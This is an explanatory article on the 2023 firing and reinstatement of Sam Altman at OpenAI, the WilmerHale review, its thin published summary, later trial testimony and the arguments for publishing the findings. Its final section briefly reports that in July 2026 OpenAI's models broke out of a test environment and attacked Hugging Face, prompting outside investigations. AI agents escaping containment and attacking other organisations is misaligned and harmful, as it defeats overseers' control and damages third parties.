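# Calls to publish the WilmerHale review of OpenAI's 2023 firing of Sam Altman

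## The firing of Sam Altman and how the review was set up

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the episode from December 2023 to March 2024, when OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's findings and kept Altman in his job. Critics have asked for a fuller account. In April 2026 the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that the investigation had produced no written report, so it is no longer clear what OpenAI would publish if it agreed to the critics' request.

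### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it placed a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit so that outsiders could invest for a capped return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $12 billion in later rounds, according to court filings that GeekWire examined. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in a 2019 email that the cap on returns was larger than 90% of public companies.

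The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission. Microsoft had approval rights over certain "Major Decisions", among them mergers and changes to the company's structure, but it had no seat on the board. In an ordinary company, shareholders who object to the firing of a chief executive can vote the directors out. OpenAI's investors had no such vote, and Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, noted criticism of a structure that let a nonprofit board remove the chief executive without consulting them. (OpenAI has since reorganised. The nonprofit now holds a minority stake in the business.)

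### Five days in November

The board had six members in November 2023. Two were Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the board. The other four decided to fire Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner of Georgetown University; and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On the evening of 16 November, they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day, a Friday. Murati had told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes earlier.

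In its public statement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that nobody had ever given him a more specific explanation than the public one, according to GeekWire. He was testifying at the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI brought by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders.

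In a May 2024 podcast covered by Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the directors and in some cases lied to them outright. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the board learned about on Twitter. Altman answered in a court filing that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about that release. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he and Farrow had found no single "smoking gun" behind the firing, only an accumulation of smaller incidents. That may partly explain why the board's statement was so bare. It also left staff and investors with very little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

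Several senior researchers quickly sided with Altman and resigned on the Friday night. Murati moved to rehire him, and by Sunday the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to take in Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later put the cost at roughly $25 billion. Nearly all of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who had helped lead the firing, said publicly that he regretted it.

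On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman's return (Fortune, 2023). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, and D'Angelo would stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would join as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November.

### What the parties agreed about an investigation

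Shear made the first public commitment to an investigation, before there was any deal. In a post on 20 November, which Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduced in full, he set out a plan for his first 30 days. The first item was to hire an independent investigator to look into "the entire process leading up to this point and generate a full report". He did not say that he would publish the report. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a Bloomberg report that Shear might step down if the directors did not clearly explain to him why they had fired Altman.

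In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an April 2026 Decoder interview, Farrow said that the departing directors then made an independent investigation a condition of their leaving, and that Altman at first resisted. Reports from the time of the negotiations are consistent with the first claim. Today in the Markets, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, reported that D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley bargained jointly and secured both an investigation and an assurance that Altman would not rejoin the board. 9to5Mac likewise listed the investigation among Altman's concessions, along with the lack of a board seat for him or Brockman and the survival of the nonprofit structure. A source in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), however, said that the investigation announced earlier in the week would continue. The directors may therefore have preserved an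 investigation that Shear had already promised rather than secured a new one.

The investigation's intended scope is less clear. Shear seemed to mean the process that led to the firing, which he thought the board had handled very badly. The Inquirer's source described an investigation of Altman and the events behind his removal. *Sam Altman Returns as OpenAI CEO* (Wodecki, 2023), citing The Verge, reported that Altman had agreed to an internal investigation of his own conduct, and a source for The Day said it would cover recent events, including Altman's role. When the new board took over, the stated scope was simply "recent events". That phrase could cover either one week in November or years of alleged evasiveness, which would require very different inquiries.

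Neither Shear nor Taylor promised to publish a report. Shear came closest to a public commitment when, as interim chief executive, he promised a "full report" two days before the deal that ended his tenure. This gave people a reason to expect a written report in late November 2023, but Taylor did not repeat the promise. In their messages to staff on 29 November, Altman and Taylor committed to an "independent review" overseen by a committee of the board, but did not mention a report. The concessions that 9to5Mac listed did not include a promise to publish either.

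### Who ran the review, and for whom

The new board formed a special committee of Taylor and Summers. In his message of 29 November, Altman had named D'Angelo as a third overseer. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why D'Angelo dropped out, but he had voted to fire Altman, and it would have been odd for him to supervise an inquiry in which he was a witness. The committee interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Taylor announced the choice on 8 December 2023, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023).

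In an internal investigation of this kind, a law firm works privately for the organisation, which in this case acted through a committee of its board. The firm does not work for the public, the staff or the executive whose conduct is in question. Its lawyers read documents and interview witnesses, but they cannot compel outsiders to talk to them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can, and in early 2024 it was looking at the same events to determine whether OpenAI had misled its investors, GZERO Media reported.

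When the lawyers finish, they report to the client, in writing or aloud as the client prefers, and the client decides who else may learn the findings. The lawyers cannot release them on their own because attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, belongs to the client. Boards sometimes publish the findings. Farrow compares the review with the inquiries into the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, which ended in public reports.

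The review therefore depended heavily on two people, Taylor and Summers. They picked the firm and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 account, gave it the "resources and authority" for the work. WilmerHale briefed them several times on its progress and conclusions. Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*. Taylor was still chair in 2026.

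### The dispute over independence

Farrow's main objection to this arrangement is that Altman, whose conduct was under review, helped choose the people who would oversee it. According to Farrow, Taylor and Summers were selected after close consultation with Altman.

Court exhibits support much of his account. On 21 November 2023, Altman was texting Nadella and other Microsoft executives about who should sit on the new board. He proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive and Taylor handling the investigation. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was uneasy. "Your future would be decided by Larry", he wrote, and he called Summers too mercurial to risk. Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement given his conversations with Summers, and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He then asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it, and Nadella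 asked for Summers's phone number.

Altman had therefore at least spoken with one of his future overseers before the appointment, and he sought the approval of OpenAI's largest investor for both. But "I'd accept it" suggests that someone else was pressing the terms on him, and Smith worried that Summers might turn on Altman, so the exchange does not read as though Altman was installing his friends. It is unclear whether Altman's "bullshit" referred to Summers, the investigation or the bargain as a whole.

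The outgoing directors also had a say. In a 2024 reply to criticism from Toner and McCauley, Taylor and Summers wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. They also presented the review as their first act in office, The Decoder reported. That is compatible with Farrow's version, since the new directors could have promptly commissioned a review that the deal already required. Altman did not get the board seat he had pushed for, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Confino (2023) in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the*.

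Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, were not disinterested in the way that a judge or an outside regulator would be. Both sides to a settlement often have a say in who judges between them, as when the parties to an arbitration agree on an arbitrator, and this doesn't make the judge corrupt. But Taylor and Summers had to work with Altman every week that the review went on, because he had gone back to running OpenAI, while three of the four directors who had fired him had left the board. Taylor had also mediated the talks that brought Altman back. A finding that Altman should go would have undone that settlement and risked a second staff revolt. As directors, Taylor and Summers would have had to deal with the consequences, though they may have been entirely willing to do so.

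Since 2011, Summers had also been a special adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI. There is no evidence that this influenced the review, and it seems a much weaker reason for doubt than the committee's position between Altman and the board he had just returned to.

The WilmerHale lawyers have defended their work as independent. Nothing in the public record shows that Altman or the committee steered their interviews or conclusions. Their defence covers how they gathered and judged the evidence, but much of the criticism concerns the two directors who received the results. Even if Sahni and Levin investigated independently, they could report their findings only to Taylor and Summers.

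## What OpenAI published and what it left out

Taylor and Summers made the outcome public on 8 March 2024 in an OpenAI announcement of about 800 words. About half of it summarized WilmerHale's review, and the rest was company news. Altman would rejoin the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board had also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. OpenAI did not say whether any of these changes responded to a problem the lawyers had found.

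### The findings

According to the summary, WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. OpenAI wrote that current and former directors and "many" employees had cooperated, but it named none of them and did not say whether anyone had refused.

The summary partly clarifies the inquiry's scope, which was unclear when it began. The lawyers examined management and governance issues that people had brought to the prior board, and others they found themselves, so they looked well beyond the five days in November. OpenAI did not say what these issues were.

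WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to his firing on 17 November. According to the review, the directors believed that removing him would ease "internal management challenges" and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that the decision did not come from worries about product safety or security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told its investors, customers and business partners.

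The published findings were more specific about the process. The directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe" and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns. WilmerHale found that the prior board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

After WilmerHale's review, the special committee recommended that the full board endorse Altman's rehiring, and the board expressed full confidence in him and Brockman. Taylor called the decision unanimous. OpenAI presented it as the directors' judgement, not as a finding by WilmerHale. The summary does not state that the firm considered Altman fit to run the company or advised keeping him.

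### What the wording leaves open

WilmerHale concluded that the prior board's public statement, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This confirmed that the directors had given their real reasons for firing Altman, but they could still have been wrong about the facts. The summary contains no finding on whether he had been candid.

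The summary does not clear Altman either. If the lawyers had concluded that the accusation was false or unsupported, OpenAI would have had strong reason to publish that, since it was about to put him back on the board. The absence of such a statement is weak evidence that they did not reach that conclusion. They may also never have tried to settle the question. A "breakdown in trust" could result from a chief executive's lies, his directors' unfounded suspicion, or some of each. On the day the summary was released, Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips* that it did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

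Gerut also recalled that the prior board had described its decision as the result of a review, but WilmerHale found that no full inquiry had taken place. Both can be true if the board's review was limited, though readers cannot tell how limited it was.

The phrase "did not mandate removal" means only that WilmerHale found the directors did not have to fire Altman. A board with broad discretion over its chief executive is rarely required to fire him. Even if Altman had misled the directors repeatedly, a careful lawyer might have concluded that they were free to keep him with a warning. The phrase would also fit if he had done nothing worse than communicate badly. Gerut read the summary as finding that the board "should not have fired Altman", which goes further than the text.

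OpenAI did not disclose what standard the lawyers applied when they concluded that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. They could have meant that no law required his dismissal, that nothing in his contract did, or that the nonprofit's mission did not. The same conduct might pass one of these tests and fail another, so the conclusion does not rule out a finding that he lied outright to the board.

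An expert witness at the Musk trial took a much stricter view. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told people that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer depended on those assumptions, and a board could refuse to accept the conduct without firing Altman. Still, it is hard to judge WilmerHale's conclusion without knowing whether the firm held Altman to a similar standard.

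The finding about safety is also narrow because it concerns the directors' motives. It does not establish that OpenAI's products were safe or that its staff had followed safety procedures. The list of excluded motives covers statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not statements to the board, which were the subject of the original accusation. A director who learns that the chief executive has misdescribed a safety approval may stop trusting him without thinking that the product is dangerous, and WilmerHale could have classed that reason as a loss of trust rather than a concern about product safety.

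The summary leaves out which statements or incidents the directors complained about and what evidence supported or undermined their complaints. It also does not show whether Taylor, Summers and the lawyers disagreed about anything, because the unanimity Taylor described was about who should lead OpenAI. How much the other directors heard is unclear too. OpenAI wrote that the special committee had expressed its confidence in Altman "with knowledge of the review's findings", but it said of the full board only that it had relied on WilmerHale's record and followed the committee's recommendation.

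### No written report

In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported that the review had produced no written report. For the two years before that, outsiders could suppose that OpenAI was withholding a document longer than its press release. "They kept it out of writing," Farrow told Decoder, adding that nothing had emerged except the press release. He said that many of the legal experts he consulted found the lack of a report extraordinary and that it shocked many people inside OpenAI.

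Farrow and Marantz had worked on the article for more than a year. They told WNYC Studios that they had interviewed more than a hundred people close to Altman and had spoken with Altman himself more than a dozen times by the end of fact-checking. Other outlets, including Tech Brew, repeated the finding in their coverage of the article, so their reports do not independently confirm it.

OpenAI's own wording fits what they found. In the summary, the company wrote that WilmerHale had "briefed" the special committee on its conclusions, but did not mention a report. It also wrote that the committee had reviewed the firm's findings, which could mean that members read a document or listened to a presentation. The lawyers have defended their work as independent, but that is a separate question from whether they should have written it down.

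The review must still have produced written records. OpenAI referred to a "record developed by WilmerHale", the firm collected 30,000 documents, and lawyers who interview dozens of people normally take notes. The missing document is one that states the lawyers' conclusions and ties them to the evidence. OpenAI, the firm's client, published the summary, which may well be the fullest written statement of the findings that exists.

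### Sutskever's memos

Much of what OpenAI left out has since become public through Musk's lawsuit. In January 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions (sworn questioning by lawyers before a trial) of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) describes the evidence.

Sutskever's evidence is the most detailed. In October 2025, according to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. One or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the directors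 should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his removal "disappear".

Sutskever wrote a second memo criticising Brockman. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge ordered him to hand it over later that month. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that some directors saw the material they received as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role. At the trial on 11 May 2026, Sutskever stood by the accusation of lying and said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026).

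Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy in his deposition, Sutskever conceded that he had checked very little of his memo. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to several other people named in the memo. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his view. He also said the process leading to the firing was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

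This strongly supports WilmerHale's finding that the directors acted without a full inquiry. It also makes the detail missing from the summary more important, because if nobody had properly tested the memo's claims in November 2023, WilmerHale had the first good opportunity to do so. The firm interviewed Sutskever and could have asked Murati, Lightcap and the others about the same incidents. OpenAI has not published what the firm learned from them about any particular claim.

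Sutskever had no obvious financial reason to damage OpenAI. He testified that he still held a stake in the company and that it was probably paying his lawyers. When asked about the review, he said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

### The dispute over safety approvals

One section of the memo concerns GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about taking the model to the board. In his deposition, he admitted that he had heard this from Murati. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

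AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, a brief digest of her testimony, reports that Murati said under oath that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from the safety board. This appears to be the same episode as the one in the memo, but her testimony is much better evidence because she was the person Altman was talking to.

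Another allegation involving Toner comes from press reporting rather than sworn testimony. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The article also says the directors were surprised to discover that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

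The allegations about approvals concern both Altman's honesty and OpenAI's safety procedures. WilmerHale could still have been right that worries about unsafe products did not drive the firing. But someone who read only the summary would probably conclude that safety had nothing to do with the dispute, even though at least one alleged lie about a safety review was in the memo the directors had.

### What the witnesses told the jury

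The former directors' sworn evidence matched the general complaint they had made in 2023. In video testimony covered by Global News, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour, and said the firing had no single cause. She said one starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide in her. In a video deposition covered by The Mendocino Voice, McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. The directors had also heard that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty.

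Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026).

These four witnesses broadly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati and the directors relied in part on Sutskever. Their testimony still goes well beyond OpenAI's summary. All four said under oath that Altman had been dishonest or that they doubted his honesty, while the summary mentioned only a loss of trust.

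Asked in testimony on 12 May whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I think so." He said he was not aware of what the other witnesses had testified but did not agree that he had lied to or misled them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He would not accept that the prior board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, much as the summary had. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and reported that he also criticised how the directors had handled his removal. His statement denies that he meant to deceive the directors, but he could still have given them a false impression unintentionally.

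Altman had been somewhat more open with Farrow and Marantz outside court. Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman acknowledged having had some problems of this kind, linked them to being a people pleaser, and said he had changed over time.

The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk had sued, claiming that OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had lied to the directors who fired him.

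## The arguments for making the review public

Musk's lawsuit made much of the former directors' case public, but OpenAI has added little to its summary of the review since March 2024. Few people have explicitly asked it to publish the review. Many more have complained that the summary lacks detail or disagreed with its conclusions, and these criticisms are easily mistaken for demands to publish.

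### Who has asked for what

Toner and McCauley were the obvious people to make that demand, but the joint statement they issued when the summary came out did not ask for the findings. In the statement, which Techlife News (2024) quoted, they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission and repeated what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". McCauley does not seem to have asked for the findings since.

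Toner may have called for the review to be published. The Decoder reported, in its account of a dispute in *The Economist* in May 2024, that she criticized OpenAI for not publishing the full results of WilmerHale's work. The Decoder didn't quote her, so it is unclear whether she demanded publication or only remarked on its absence. She has called much more clearly for other kinds of disclosure. In an April 2024 TED talk, covered in Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies* (2024), she said that AI companies should have to tell the public what their systems can do and how they manage the risks, and should let outside auditors check their work.

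Commentators who followed the affair closely were mostly resigned to not seeing the full report. In March 2024 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the investigation "probably was not real", partly because a witness had told *The Washington Post* that WilmerHale offered no confidential way to share information. He did not expect to see the full report that year, and said no more about it. He also reproduced a forecast by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who thought the inquiry too narrow to threaten Altman and expected most of its report to disappear from view. Both assumed that a full report existed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, mentioned in passing that OpenAI had not posted the full report. After the *New Yorker* article appeared in April 2026, Marcus suggested a different remedy, outside review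 of Altman's decisions, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*.

The front page and press release of *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a large compilation of criticism from June 2025, do not mention WilmerHale, though a call to publish the review would have fit naturally there. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, assembled the compilation from legal complaints, press reports and open letters, much of it already public, according to *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). The front page proposes reforms that include carefully vetting leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest, and the press release adds profit caps and stronger oversight. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, called the work "an archival project" that left readers to draw their own conclusions, in The Verge's *The OpenAI Files will help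 you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025).

Former employees have campaigned too, but about OpenAI's structure. Fortune reported that a group of them appealed to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the company's plan to reorganise.

Members of Congress have written to Altman repeatedly, but no legislator appears to have requested WilmerHale's findings. In a July 2024 letter posted by the Office of Senator Schatz, five senators asked about safety testing and the treatment of whistleblowers. A month later Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a representative from Massachusetts, recounted the firing and quoted the prior board's complaint about candour. They asked for OpenAI's new conflict-of-interest policy and a list of the audit committee's investigations into Altman's conflicts, with the outcome of each. The House Oversight Committee (2026) raised similar issues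 on 8 May 2026, when its chairman, James Comer, requested a briefing and documents going back to 2015, a month after Farrow and Marantz's article came out. WilmerHale's findings might have helped with both this inquiry and Warren and Trahan's.

Farrow has come closest to a general demand, suggesting to Decoder that lawmakers could impose stricter requirements for written public records of internal investigations like this one. He added that he was not there to recommend particular policies. Such a rule would apply to future reviews but would do little about this one, because the lawyers had already delivered its conclusions orally.

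Few identifiable people have explicitly demanded the review's publication. Arguments for publishing it are easier to find, though people have often made them about other issues, usually OpenAI's restructuring or the safety of its models.

### What a public mission requires

One argument for publication rests on OpenAI's legal form. The nonprofit exists to benefit humanity, people who run an organisation for others' benefit owe them an account of how they run it, and few decisions mattered more to the mission than whether to keep Altman. Johnston stated the first premise most strongly in Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), saying that the nonprofit structure creates "a fiduciary duty to humanity", owed to every one of his readers. Orson Aguilar, who co-chairs a coalition of civic groups called EyesOnOpenAI,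 also criticised OpenAI's secrecy when the advocacy group Encode promoted an open letter that Toner and Marcus had signed. He said OpenAI held billions in charitable assets but was "operating behind closed doors".

Even if OpenAI owes the public an account, it is difficult to show that it must publish one. In American charity law, a state attorney general usually acts on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain, an open letter against the restructuring, relied on this principle. It addressed the attorneys general as OpenAI's primary regulators, with the power to protect the public as its beneficiary. If that is right, OpenAI could fulfil much of its duty by giving WilmerHale's findings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in confidence.

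People who doubt that the attorneys general will use what they are given have a reason to want the review published as well. EyesOnOpenAI seems to have had such doubts by May 2026. During the Musk trial, it asked Bonta to revisit the deal that had let OpenAI restructure, citing new evidence of governance failures, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

The restructuring has also narrowed the argument. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) described safety and security decisions as the one narrow domain where the nonprofit still had total control. Some of the allegations against Altman fall within that domain because they concern what he told colleagues and directors about safety approvals, but complaints that he played executives off against each other are harder to connect to safety or security.

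### Who needs the evidence

A more practical argument is that the people who have to decide whether to trust Altman need to see the evidence. When the review began, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) quoted Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at Carlton Fields, who said that such investigations can rebuild the faith of employees and investors. If the review was partly meant to do that, a summary that nobody outside could check was a poor way to do it.

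According to Farrow, several investors who fought for Altman's return in November 2023 now think they would have worried more had they known what the directors were alleging. Their claim is believable because the directors explained themselves very badly that week. Others disagree, however, and it is easy to claim such hindsight once an executive's reputation has slipped.

The argument is stronger for ordinary employees and small donors than for regulators, who can demand evidence themselves, or big investors, who can bargain for it. Nearly all the staff had threatened to quit in support of Altman before anyone investigated him, though, and it is hard to know how many would have changed their minds after reading a longer account.

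Sworn testimony has since supplied much of the detail that the summary lacked, but it does not include a judgement by anyone who had read the documents and questioned both sides privately. WilmerHale was in a position to give one. Without it, readers have drawn their own conclusions. The Information reported that OpenAI's board said the investigation had "exonerated" Altman, though the summary contained no finding that he had been candid.

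### Who should decide what comes out

Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, so critics can argue that they should not decide alone what the public learns, even if both acted in good faith.

Farrow's reporting suggests that very few people may have known the findings. He and Marantz asked Altman whether anyone besides the two overseers had received the oral briefing. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow thinks it was untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. He also said that some board members were complaining that they should have been given the briefing. If his source is right, directors responsible for supervising Altman had no better account of his conduct than newspaper readers had.

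That would be a serious failing, but the first remedy is to brief the directors. The argument supports taking the disclosure decision away from Taylor and Summers, and publication is only one way to do that. OpenAI could also have let someone with no stake in the settlement decide, or let the lawyers write the public account in their own words.

The law firm Morgan Lewis did the latter for the broadcaster NPR in 2018, after allegations of sexual harassment against Michael Oreskes, its former head of news. The firm interviewed 86 current and former employees and wrote that no representative of NPR had edited its report, according to *Inside the Morgan Lewis Investigation* (2018). NPR still set the scope. Oreskes had also resigned by then, so NPR did not have to keep working with the man the report described.

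The argument that other AI companies could learn from the affair seems to me the weakest of the four.

  

The main lesson for other boards is to gather first-hand evidence and hear from the chief executive before firing him, and they can already learn that from the summary and Sutskever's deposition. Publishing an account of the incidents would help them recognise evasiveness early. But few AI companies have ever had a nonprofit board that could remove the chief executive, so the lessons may not apply widely.

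### The exchange in *The Economist*

In May 2024 the former and current directors argued in public, though only one side had WilmerHale's findings. Toner and McCauley opened with a guest article on Sunday 26 May. Zaheer Kachwala of Reuters reported in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* that they stood by the firing because the board had a duty to provide independent oversight and protect the mission. They thought OpenAI's experiment in self-governance was going badly, and pointed to Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff. According to The Decoder, they also accused him of working against oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

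Taylor and Summers replied that Thursday. They cited WilmerHale's finding that the firing had not arisen from concerns about safety or the pace of development, and noted that Toner and McCauley had taken part in the review. They said that in six months of almost daily contact, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Toner had complained that the board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. Taylor and Summers answered that the underlying model had been out for eight months and that nobody could have foreseen the product's success. They agreed with their critics that AI needs effective regulation.

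Their reply deserves some weight because they had heard the lawyers' conclusions and had watched Altman at work since Toner and McCauley left. But WilmerHale was investigating him for about half of those six months, which gave him a strong reason to be forthcoming, and his behaviour towards a new board is weak evidence of what he had told the old one.

According to The Decoder's paraphrase, Taylor and Summers wrote that the review showed safety concerns had not made a change of leadership necessary. The finding OpenAI published concerned only the directors' motives, and a board can overlook a good reason for firing someone. WilmerHale may have gone further in its briefings, Taylor and Summers may have overstated the published finding, or The Decoder's paraphrase may be loose. Readers had no fuller account of the findings to check the claim against.

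Marcus objected that the directors Taylor and Summers were rebutting a claim the prior board had never made. That board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, and Marcus noted that they did not use the word. They also left out the breakdown in trust, although OpenAI had published that finding itself. This criticism is fair, but Marcus then put too much weight on OpenAI's silence. Because OpenAI had not blamed the breakdown wholly on the prior directors' imagination, he thought it safe to conclude that Altman's actions had contributed to it.

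Toner was also asking for trust, since she said in her podcast interview that week that she could not share all her examples. A fuller account of the review might have embarrassed either side, which is a better reason to want one than confidence about whom it would vindicate. However, Taylor and Summers relied mainly on a finding that had been public since March, and they could hardly have defended Altman without mentioning the investigation into him.

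### Two cases from 2026

Some of these arguments would apply to any internal review at an AI company. OpenAI handled two very differently in 2026.

In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner called on OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from what had happened. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the groups for the analysis and limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. METR said that OpenAI had supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity.

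OpenAI thus chose the investigators and set their limits, much as its special committee had chosen WilmerHale, but this time the investigators published their own analysis. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics thought the six days of access OpenAI had given the two groups were too few. On 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to Altman that OpenAI had still not released the logs he had asked for.

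The second case began a month later, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face analysis, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter denying leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of a new model, and denying any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

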